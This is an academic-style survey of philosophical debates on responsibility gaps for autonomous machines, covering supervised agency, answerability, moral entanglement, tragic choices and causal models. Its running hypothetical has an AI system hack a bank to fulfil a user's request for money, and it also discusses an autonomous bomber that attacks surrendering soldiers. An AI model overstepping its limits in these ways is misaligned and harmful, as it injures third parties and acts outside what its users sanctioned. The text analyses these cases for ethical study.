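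Nyholm compares a self-driving car with a small child. The car drives to its destination, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can take over the driving or update its software. It therefore has supervised agency, but it can't discuss whether it should have overtaken another car.

Nyholm then asks who started the activity. If a child plays with her toys while her father watches, she is acting on her own. If he tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, they are collaborating, even though she does most of the work. Nyholm thinks the car is like the child raking leaves, because people choose its goals.

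If an adult took a child along to rob a bank, and the child held the gun and did most of the work while the adult supervised, we would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks we should hold people who use robots responsible in the same way.

The responsible person isn't always the user. In 2016, a man died when his Tesla, driving on autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's test cars hit a bus earlier that year, Google accepted some responsibility. Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, depending on who was supervising the car. He suggests finding the responsible people by asking who could start or stop the machine, who was best placed to watch it, whose preferences it followed and who understood roughly how it worked.

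In the bank-account case, the answer to most of these questions is the developers. Brown chose the goal and could perhaps have stopped the system, but he had no idea how it would make money. The developers understood the system better, decided how it should behave and could update it.

Nyholm concedes that if people lost all control of a machine, there could be a genuine responsibility gap. He compares this with a military robot that appears on a battlefield from nowhere. Someone made Brown's system, but a program that works for hours unwatched is closer to the limits of Nyholm's account than a car with an alert driver is.

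Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible but thinks he gives the wrong reason. Two people who go for a walk together are doing something different from two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that the first pair have a shared intention. On Michael Bratman's account, which is probably the most favourable to Nyholm, this means roughly that

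1. each intends that *they* go for a walk;
2. each intends to do so because of the other's intention as well as their own, and in a way that fits both their plans;
3. both of them know all this.

A self-driving car doesn't need to share an intention with its passenger. It can aim for an address while the passenger intends to use the car to get home. Other accounts of shared intention are even less helpful to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert's requires commitments that only moral agents can make, and John Searle's treats shared intentions as a basic biological phenomenon.

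Köhler proposes instead that people use these machines as instruments, much as they use horses and police dogs. We already have norms for using animals. A trainer who sells a police dog must train it properly, make sure the handler can control it and warn him of any dangers. The handler must keep it away from bystanders. If either of them neglects these duties and the dog bites someone, he is responsible. Köhler thinks AI developers and users have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over a machine than a trainer has over a dog. Köhler would likewise explain the robbery by saying that the adult uses the child.

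Köhler isn't much worried by a machine's unpredictability. Sending an armed robot into battle is reckless if nobody can predict what it will do, but someone who uses a generally reliable machine with a small chance of hurting someone is taking an ordinary risk. He sees no moral difference between a dog and a randomly behaving machine if each has a 5 per cent chance of harming a bystander.

Köhler's account seems better than Nyholm's because it gets the same results without attributing shared intentions to cars. But it makes responsibility depend on whether someone took too much risk or was careless. If the risk was small and everyone was careful, Köhler says we should call the harm an accident and accept that no one is responsible.

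### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a similar accident, in which a human lorry driver hits and kills a child who has run into the road. He is sober, alert and well trained, and he hasn't broken any rules.

Nobody should blame the driver. But while a passer-by who saw the accident can wish that the child hadn't died, the driver will also wish that *he* hadn't killed her, and he may want to do something to make up for it. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. Other people will rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but they would be disturbed if he agreed at once, said it was just bad luck and drove on.

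The case belongs to a wider debate about *moral luck*, which occurs when people judge someone partly by things outside that person's control. In the standard example, two drivers carelessly run the same red light. One kills a child and the other gets a ticket. Most people blame the first driver more, but the only difference is that a child happened to be crossing. That judgment conflicts with the equally common belief that blame should depend only on what a person controls.

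Susan Wolf tries to accommodate both reactions. She thinks outsiders should blame the two careless drivers equally, but the one who killed a child ought to feel worse, because a decent person accepts a special connection with what he has done, even beyond his fault. The lorry driver is a more extreme case because he did nothing wrong, so he has no blame that bad luck could increase. If he owes the child's parents anything, it is only because he hit her.

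Now suppose an AI system was driving the lorry, and its developers, testers and owner had all been as careful as anyone could expect. Köhler's answer is consistent, but it leaves the parents with less than they would have had from a human driver, who would at least have gone to see them.

### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that the developers should take responsibility for such a harm even though they aren't to blame for it. He models this on how people already respond to harm done by someone close to them. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into her cousin's lap at a family dinner, her parents apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help to clean up. If they only told her off, as a stranger might, we would think they hadn't understood what it means to be a parent.

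Goetze says the parents are *morally entangled* with what their daughter does. Entanglement arises when it is unclear where one agent's contribution ends and another's begins. Her parents have influenced her for years, so nobody can fully separate their agency from hers. The same is true to some extent of dog owners and their dogs, or of employees and their company. Goetze thinks even the lorry driver is entangled with his past self, because he can't help asking what he might have done differently.

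Developers are entangled with their systems partly because they choose the training data and the goals and decide when the training has succeeded. Their intentions therefore help shape what the system does, even if it largely programs itself. Their professional role also entangles them, since they are usually best placed to anticipate harm and to correct the system afterwards. If an autonomous drone mistakes a girl with a walkie-talkie for an enemy and kills her, Goetze thinks its developers should take on some of the duties that a guilty person would have. They might apologise, explain what happened, compensate the family or stop working on weapons. The soldiers and politicians who deployed the drone are entangled with it too.

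Goetze prefers this to a new legal or professional rule because it builds on habits people already have, and he thinks rules imposed from above look arbitrary. It also explains why developers can take some credit when their systems do good, just as a dog's owner can when the dog rescues someone.

One weakness of the account is that the strength of these duties depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity. Strong entanglements create obligations, while weak ones create only some reason to act. Goetze uses this to explain why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. But then a developer whose work is central to her identity would owe the drone's victims more than would a colleague who wrote the same code and thinks of it only as a job. That seems unfair to the more committed developer, and the victims have no reason to care how much the work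 means to each of them.

### Strict moral answerability

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, avoids this problem by making answerability depend on what people did and what their duties were. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if

1. he caused it or contributed to it, and
2. he had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener calls this answerability *strict* because it doesn't require fault. The lorry driver meets both conditions. He killed the child, and every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people. He did everything that duty required, but he is still answerable because the harm happened.

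Many philosophers would disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was good. Kiener replies with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today but stay at home, the reason remains even if I was justified in staying. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, after the child's death, the driver's reason to protect her becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering her parents when they ask what happened. If he told them it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them and so harm them again.

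Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver should do after the accident, not as something he has proved. It probably does explain why the driver can't just leave. A critic could reply that the driver ought to talk to the parents out of kindness, and that they have no right to demand it. If he refuses, he has let the parents down on either explanation, but on Kiener's he has also denied them something they had a right to.

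The driver need only answer that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. This gives the parents the facts and assures them that he took their child's life seriously. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can also escape blame by showing that he was careful.

When Kiener replaces the driver with an AI system, he finds many people who meet both conditions. In one example, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the two choices together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. A small contribution may weaken someone's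 duty to answer, but it doesn't remove it. His view excludes only people who contributed nothing, such as an engineer whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash but never came into play.

The same reasoning applies to testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Kiener therefore sees an *abundance* of responsible people where others see a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a gap.

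When many people are answerable, it would be impractical to demand answers from all of them, but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer. If Carol takes responsibility, the victims can question her without treating her unfairly, and she isn't inventing her responsibility, because she was already answerable. This is attractive, but it depends on Carol's willingness, and her employer's lawyers may well advise her to keep quiet. If she does, the victims still have no fair way to choose whom to question.

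The second condition could also be a problem. It's less clear that Brown had a duty to guard against bank robbery when he asked a program for money than that carmakers have a duty to guard against crashes. Kiener assumes that everybody who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with what they are doing. But perhaps nobody has a duty to guard against a completely new type of harm, in which case his conditions would make nobody answerable for it.

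### Answering for what nobody could control

Both accounts ask people to answer for things they couldn't control, which the control condition on blame is meant to prevent. How bad this is depends on what answering involves. It doesn't seem unfair to expect the lorry driver to visit the parents and tell them what happened, but making him give up his job or savings would be much harder to justify. Kiener asks for fairly little, while Goetze's list includes compensation, which may be a lot to ask of someone who did nothing wrong.

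The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a thousand people buy the same self-driving car and look after it equally well, and one of the cars kills somebody. Its owner may have to face a grieving family while the other 999 owners owe nobody anything. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin thought it unfair to let responsibility depend on luck. According to Nyholm, they proposed that all users share it through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would spread the cost, but it wouldn't give the family an explanation of what happened.

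The difficulty for developers is scale. The lorry driver will probably have one such accident in his life, but an engineer whose code runs in a million cars could be answerable for hundreds of deaths without ever making a mistake. If she took each death as hard as the driver does, she could hardly go on working. Her company could answer on her behalf, but a press statement is a poor substitute for a personal visit like the driver's.

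There is also a tension in holding that machines can't be responsible but faultless people can. Hakli and Mäkelä excuse robots because robots lack autonomy, while Kiener holds engineers answerable for crashes beyond their control. These positions are compatible if blame and answerability have different conditions. But then the machine might be answerable too, since it contributed to the harm and may be able to explain it in more detail than anyone else.

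The best reply is that answering someone involves more than explaining. The driver assures the parents that he cared about their child's safety, and a machine that cares about nothing can't honestly say that. So we probably need part of Véliz's argument to show that strict answerability applies only to people.

Even if it does, the careful engineers in the lorry case still don't deserve blame. Kiener accepts this. He doesn't want to abolish blame, and he would let the parents blame an engineer if the engineers' answers showed she had been careless. But if nobody was careless, he thinks those who still see a gap must explain why the parents need someone to blame once they have had an honest answer.

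## The view that sometimes no one is responsible

When a self-driving lorry kills a child although everyone was careful, Kiener thinks that many people must answer the parents' questions, but nobody is to blame. Other philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that machines do. They disagree about how much this matters. Some accept it in exchange for useful machines, while others see it as a reason to ban them. Still others think that nothing is missing when nobody is responsible, or even that people are sometimes better off that way.

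### Machines that learn on the job

The debate began in 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He starts with the simpler case of a candle. If it burns down a house, we normally hold the owner responsible, but if it explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias thinks this is because the owner knows what candles do, so she can control an ordinary flame but not an explosion.

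Sometimes nobody has control of a machine. For example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society simply bears it.

He then imagines that the vehicle steers itself. It chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each stretch was. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

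His argument is roughly this:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. To have control, she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
3. Some machines change their own rules during use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or prevent some of the things they do.
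4. So nobody has enough control over those actions.
5. So we can't justly hold anybody responsible for them.
6. So society must either stop using these machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Matthias thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic, because simpler programs can't handle tasks like traffic control or exploring planets. He concludes that we have to find a way to deal with the gap in both morality and law.

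The third premise depends on how the machines work. A conventional programmer writes every line, so any error is her own. But a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors in order to improve. Matthias describes a group of lifts that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but it can't guarantee that every passenger will avoid a long wait.

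The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker. People can have control over a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. They couldn't predict which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but they chose a design that would give one to more of them. Matthias says we can't justly hold the programmer responsible, because he did the best he could. It seems more natural to say that he is responsible for the trade-off and made it well. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make mistakes, but we don't usually require a guarantee before we hold manufacturers responsible for a known risk.

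His remote-controlled Mars vehicle also shows that a responsibility gap can arise without a learning machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms that many people contributed to but none of them is clearly to blame for. They think AI makes this problem worse. A crash in a partly automated car may involve its driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers who supplied data, and several public agencies, and the software may be too opaque for any of them to understand.

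### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There was no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that prisoners would be too expensive to guard. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, but Sparrow rejects every candidate for the charge here:

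- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns may make choices they couldn't predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer** accepts the risk of stray shells when he orders artillery fire. But shells don't choose targets. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold him responsible for its decisions.
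- **The machine** could be responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. Smashing it might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it wouldn't be a punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that might move us to pity.

Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias doesn't use. He thinks a war can be just only if we can hold somebody responsible for the people killed in it. He thinks we owe this even to our enemies, because otherwise we treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, but thinks it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. So he concludes that armies, at least, should not use such machines, which is the option Matthias thought unrealistic.

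Sparrow thinks that having a human approve every attack would solve the problem for a while, but that armies would come under pressure to drop the requirement, since battles may become too fast for human decisions and the enemy can jam the radio link. Even with human approval, a pilot might rely on a computer to tell friends from enemies, and the computer could be wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control completely but too immature to be responsible for what they do. He says that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible. That is hard to believe, since most people would blame the commander who armed the children, just as they would blame the adult in Nyholm's example of a bank robbery. An agent's independence doesn't always relieve other people of responsibility, especially if the agent can't be held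 responsible itself.

Sparrow could reply that it is wrong to use child soldiers at all, while an officer who uses a well-tested weapon may have done nothing wrong. That is a fair point, but it means the gap depends on how careful the officer was, as it does for Köhler, and not just on how autonomous the weapon is.

### Five kinds of gap

People harmed by a machine may be compensated even when no one is to blame. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, takes a list of five possible gaps from the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert report on driverless cars. "Accountability" here has its everyday meaning of explaining oneself in public, not the meaning Floridi and Sanders gave it.

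The table applies the list to two earlier stories. In one, Henry Brown's AI system robs a bank, which is an unforeseen harm. In the other, the repair robot in the coal mine faces a forced choice.

| Gap | What is missing | The bank robbery | The mine train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm publicly | Likely if nobody can find out why the system chose theft | Unlikely if the robot followed a known rule |
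| Culpability | Someone to blame | Arises if everyone took reasonable care | Arises if the robot's choice was right and nobody caused the emergency through carelessness |
| Compensation | Someone to pay | Avoidable with insurance | Avoidable with insurance |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent or reduce the harm | Arises if nobody had reason to guard against this kind of harm | Arises if nobody had a duty to decide in advance what the robot should do |
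| Virtue | Someone who tries to be the sort of person who takes responsibility | Possible, but surprise alone doesn't cause it | Likely, because people would rather leave such a choice to the machine |

The culpability gap has a different explanation in each story. Brown and the developers might have an excuse, because they didn't foresee the robbery. The mine robot's programmers knew that it might kill someone to save others, so they would need a justification instead. The obligation gap in the bank story would probably end after the first robbery, because the developers would then know what to guard against. In the mine, the duty could exist from the start, because someone can decide what a robot should do before a train loses its brakes.

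The expert group wanted to address all five problems. According to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), its recommendations included a duty to explain what vehicles do, a fair system for deciding who is culpable, and payments to crash victims.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a slightly different list, which separates the public's right to an explanation from the explanations that people owe each other in private life and at work. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis, even though nobody has been harmed. Like Véliz, they worry that developers and operators who can escape blame will be less careful.

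### Is anything missing?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap at all. As Danaher summarises the argument, there are two possibilities:

1. If we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible for it, so there is no gap.
2. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. Nothing is missing, so again there is no gap.

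Nobody sees a responsibility gap when lightning sets fire to a barn. Tigard also thinks that responsibility is flexible enough to cope with new technology. We can turn to designers, programmers and users after something goes wrong, or try to improve how the machine behaves in future.

The argument is right that wanting somebody to blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy. But unlike a lightning strike, replacing lorry drivers with machines is a company's choice. Some of the human drivers would have been careless, and the families of their victims could have blamed them. After the change, some families may have nobody to blame. If Tigard is right, it would be a mistake for them to demand a culprit, but that doesn't show that the company was entitled to put them in this position. Sparrow could accept Tigard's whole reply, since he thinks it is wrong to use autonomous weapons because nobody can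 fittingly be blamed for what they do.

Some people will keep looking for a culprit even if philosophers conclude that no one is responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) describes Danaher's earlier argument that people want to punish someone for a harm and may pick a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment.

There are also doubts about Tigard's positive proposal. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) asks how we could ensure that measures against designers match the harm an opaque neural network does. Debugging the network is sensible, but it doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people hold each other responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but finds no clear account in his work of what justifies this. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it argues that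 these practices are justified because they help make people more responsible. If so, it might be worth demanding answers from developers even when they don't yet deserve blame.

### Tragic choices

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides the participants in this debate into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Danaher goes further than the first two groups. Like Tigard, he thinks it can be a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, but he also thinks it can be good if nobody is.

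Danaher's argument starts from *tragic choices*, in which no decision can satisfy all the competing moral claims. Even the best option leaves a *moral remainder*, something the person still owes or has reason to regret. He takes these ideas from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Tessman distinguishes moral dilemmas from ordinary conflicts, in which one obligation may override the other. In a dilemma, neither obligation seems to outweigh the other, and nobody can fulfil both.

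Danaher's example is a doctor with two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, who has the time and resources to save only one. Normally she would have a duty to save both. There are two common arguments that this isn't a real dilemma:

- Nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The doctor can't save both patients, so she has no duty to save both.
- She should compare the consequences, perhaps by counting years of life adjusted for their quality. If she would save more of these by treating the 50-year-old, that is her duty, and it overrides any duty to the other patient.

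Williams replied by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. If a man thinks he got married on a Friday and then finds out that the date was a Saturday, he drops his old belief completely. But if he wants to spend the summer in Aruba and also in New York, going to Aruba doesn't stop him from wanting to see New York. Williams thought moral obligations are like desires in this respect. The doctor who saves the younger patient will still feel that she has failed the older one.

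A feeling of guilt can be mistaken, but Tessman gives two reasons to think this one isn't. Values come in different kinds, so a gain in one doesn't cancel a loss in another. And each person is unique and equally valuable, so a duty to one person can't be exchanged for a duty to someone else. The second reason is more relevant to the doctor, because both patients need the same thing from her.

It also suggests an answer to the argument from impossibility. The doctor could have saved either the 80-year-old or the 50-year-old, but not both. A defender of dilemmas can therefore say that she had a duty to save each patient without having a duty to save both together.

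Danaher accepts that all this is controversial, and suggests as a fallback that it may be enough that these choices *seem* tragic to people, or that people can't be sure they aren't. This makes his argument easier to accept, but it changes what a remainder is. A doctor's doubts about whether she chose correctly may burden her, but they don't mean that she owes her patient anything.

### Three ways of coping, and a fourth

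Suppose the two patients both need a ventilator and the hospital has only one. Danaher describes three ways in which the doctor might cope.

The doctor might convince herself that the choice wasn't tragic, which Danaher calls *illusionism*. She tells herself that the 50-year-old was the better choice on the numbers and that she has nothing to regret. This could help her stay cheerful and keep working, whereas a doctor who brooded over every such case might become unable to decide anything. But it requires her to ignore part of the truth, and she may stop believing it if she has to make the same choice every week. Danaher also counts the philosophical arguments against dilemmas as a sophisticated form of illusionism, which is unfair to anyone with good reasons for believing them.

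She might instead use *delegation*, letting a colleague, a committee or a coin decide. Danaher compares this with two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They go to an arbitrator, who would be useless if he just told them to divide it fairly. Delegation moves the burden to someone who may be better able to bear it, but that person may suffer too. Someone who always delegates may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.

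Finally, she might make the choice herself and accept responsibility for it, which Danaher calls *responsibilisation*. Most people admire this, but the older patient's family may blame her for a decision that had no good answer, and she may blame herself even more harshly. When machines are involved, the wrong person may get the blame. Danaher cites the researcher Elish, who argues that users of self-driving systems can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for technology they had no say in designing.

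Suppose the hospital has a program that allocates ventilators. It weighs the patients' chances of survival and other factors, and chooses the 50-year-old. The doctor doesn't have to choose, no committee member is distressed by having chosen, and the program presumably feels nothing. Danaher thinks this gives people the benefits of delegation with fewer of its drawbacks.

But they get the full benefit only if they accept a responsibility gap. If the hospital later traces the decision back to the doctor and blames her, she is no better off than before. The main benefit comes earlier, when everyone agrees that it isn't her job to make the choice or bear its moral burden. Of the five gaps, Danaher mostly welcomes those in obligation and virtue, and the gap in culpability follows from them.

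He limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He adds that machines won't help if they can suffer from making such decisions, though he considers that unlikely with the technology of 2022. He also thinks people need to keep enough decisions for themselves to stay capable of making them.

Danaher uses Facebook's content moderators to illustrate how delegating a task can harm the people who take it on, since they look at traumatic material so that others don't have to. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed his paper for Jotwell in 2022, thinks the same reasoning could apply to drone operators and people who review police videos. She remains inclined to close responsibility gaps but finds his challenge useful. The moderators are an imperfect example, though, because they seem to suffer mainly from what they have to look at rather than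 from having to choose. A machine could spare them the material even if their managers stayed fully responsible for what it deleted.

### Four objections

Danaher considers four objections to his proposal.

One objection is that a lottery would do just as well. If three sailors are on a sinking raft that can carry only two, they can draw lots, and the hospital could do the same with its ventilator. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often a good idea and points out that machines can run them. But when a health service divides its budget between many hospitals and treatments, the options aren't equally good, and people want a method that weighs the reasons for each.

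This reply is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for him. If some ways of weighing the reasons are better than others, we can criticise whoever chose the weights. If none are, the weighing is mostly for show, and it would be more honest to use a lottery. He could rightly say that even a well-weighed decision leaves a remainder, but someone is still responsible for weighing the reasons well.

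**People are still responsible for delegating.** The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that someone who delegates a decision keeps all her responsibility for the result. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing its budget themselves, why should they escape by letting a machine do it? Danaher accepts that they are responsible for choosing to delegate, but he gives three reasons to think that they needn't be responsible for the result:

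- It can be right to delegate a decision even if the decision itself has no right answer. The farmers were right to go to an arbitrator, whatever he then decided.
- If people understood how tragic these choices are, they would be slower to blame anyone for delegating them.
- Perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place, even without a machine.

The comparison with the arbitrator doesn't help much, because the farmers can ask him for his reasons and complain if he took a bribe. The last reason is the most important, but it doesn't require machines. If it is unfair to blame a doctor for a tragic choice, her colleagues and the family can stop blaming her now. Danaher hopes that machines will break a habit of blame that people find hard to give up. This prediction about psychology may be right, but people might just as easily start blaming whoever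 bought the machine.

Companies will use machines to hide their own choices. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering*. Their example is Facebook, which allowed advertisers to target antisemites and then pointed to the complexity of its algorithm. Danaher replies that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, there is nothing of value to launder. He still wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests that social insurance could pay for unexpected harm.

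An open discussion would help, but it has to cover the earlier decisions that led to the choice as well as the choice itself. The doctor's choice between the two patients may be tragic, but she had only one ventilator because of a stingy decision made earlier. A hospital that had saved money on equipment would have a strong incentive to call the situation a tragedy and leave the choice to a program. Whoever set the budget should stay responsible for it, even if nobody is to blame for what happens at the bedside.

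**Machines might make tragic choices harder to ignore.** Several American states used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly gave high risk scores to black people more often than to white people. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that some plausible standards of fairness can't all be met at once. A judge can leave such a trade-off vague, but a programmer may have to write it down, which could force people to see exactly what they are sacrificing.

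Danaher admits that some machines would have this effect, and that it can be good. But he says that people can also design systems as vague as human judges, and that opacity is sometimes an advantage. This is his least convincing reply. He told us to delegate only when we are confident that a system deals properly with the moral trade-offs, and it is hard to be confident of that if we have deliberately hidden them. The hospital could test the program on thousands of past cases, but the staff would then learn which patients it tends to sacrifice. If they chose not to look, they would be practising the illusionism that he criticised earlier.

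Danaher concedes that choosing between these ways of coping is itself a kind of tragic choice. A hospital that delegates still gives up some of the value of taking responsibility.

### Does delegation remove the remainder?

After the 80-year-old dies, his daughter asks the doctor why he didn't get the ventilator. The doctor can truthfully say that she didn't make the decision, and she may sleep better than if she had. If the moral remainder is only the doctor's distress, as Danaher's fallback suggests, the program has removed some of it. But a sedative might do that too, without settling what the hospital owed the patient.

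Williams and Tessman seem to mean more than distress. On Tessman's account, the hospital had a duty to the father that saving another patient couldn't cancel. The duty depends on his need and his being a patient there, and neither changes when a program makes the choice. If the duty survives a doctor's decision, it should survive a program's too. Delegation therefore hides this part of the remainder, and it may make things worse if everyone at the hospital believes there is nothing left to say to the daughter.

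The remainder also differs from what Williams's lorry driver feels. He never chose to hit the child, whereas the hospital set up a system knowing it would turn some patients away. That gives the hospital more to explain, even if its system was the best available.

Danaher is still right that blaming the doctor would be cruel and pointless, and that a good program could spare her some of the burden. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) proposes another way to lighten it, which is for people to share the responsibility that opaque medical systems leave unassigned, so that no single doctor bears it all. The hospital could combine the two ideas by letting the program choose and then sending someone to tell the daughter how it chose, who approved it, and that her father had a claim to the ventilator that the hospital didn't meet.

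## Is the machine a cause of the harm or only a link in the chain?

All three views of responsibility assume that the machine helped to cause the harm. But even a program that empties hundreds of bank accounts does so because a user asked it for money, because developers released it, and perhaps because the bank's security was poor. We need some way to tell which of these were causes.

### The but-for test

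Lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Mary would not have broken her arm if John had not touched the button on the gym wall, so by this test he caused her injury.

The but-for test counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a train that leaves late because of someone's carelessness and runs into a flood much further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, yet hardly anyone would say that the delay caused it.

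The but-for test also misses some causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the test. Billy's throw fails too, so by this test neither child broke the bottle. Courts have had the same trouble with cases of two fires, either of which alone would have burned down the house.

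### Causal models

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl deal with such cases by building a small model of what happened. There are four steps:

1. **Choose variables.** Each stands for something that might have gone differently. For the bottle, they are whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether Suzy's rock hits, whether Billy's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
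2. **Write equations** for how the variables depend on each other. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit first. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.
3. **Intervene.** Set one variable to a different value by hand, ignoring its own equation, and work out what follows.
4. **Consider a contingency.** While intervening, hold some of the other variables fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, they may only be held at the values they actually had.

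An event is then a cause of an outcome if

- both of them actually happened;
- changing the event would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values;
- no smaller part of the event would have been enough. (Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, so did dropping it and sneezing.)

Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we may hold the variable for his rock hitting it at 0. If we then stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we stop Billy instead, the bottle shatters whatever we hold fixed, so his throw wasn't a cause.

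We blame the breakage on Suzy precisely because her rock hit and Billy's didn't. This is Halpern's reason for holding Billy's rock back when asking what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, even though his rock would then have hit.

Oddly, under this definition, if an arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning each suffice to burn down a forest, neither is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that what we call causes in everyday speech are often parts of causes in this sense.

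### Who caused the bank robbery?

The story of Henry Brown needs only four variables:

- *R* = 1 if Brown requests money;
- *H* = 1 if the AI system chooses hacking as the means;
- *W* = 1 if the bank's security is weak;
- *L* = 1 if the clients lose their money.

Some versions of Carro and Lagnado's story mention that the system found security flaws at the bank, so let's assume it needed them. The equations are *H* = *R* and *L* = *H* × *W*. In the story, every variable is 1.

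We can now change these variables one at a time. If *R* = 0, Brown makes no request, the system doesn't hack and the money is safe. If *H* = 0, Brown still makes his request but the system meets it some other way, and again *L* = 0. If *W* = 0, the system tries to break in but fails, so *L* = 0 here too. All three are therefore causes, even by the simple but-for test.

So the machine's choice is both a cause of the loss and a link between Brown's request and the loss. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to the idea that AI systems as such inflict harm, and thinks the real difficulty is that so many people's conduct contributes to it. The model supports the point about many contributors, but changing the system's choice alone would have saved the money, so there is no reason to exclude that choice from the causes.

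The but-for test can still fail here, because the system has millions of users. Suppose another user, Nadia, types the same request a minute after Brown, and the system would have robbed the same accounts for her if it hadn't already done so for him. Brown's request then fails the test. But the system never robbed the accounts for Nadia. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Brown's request, the clients keep their money. His request is therefore a cause and hers isn't, just as with Suzy and Billy.

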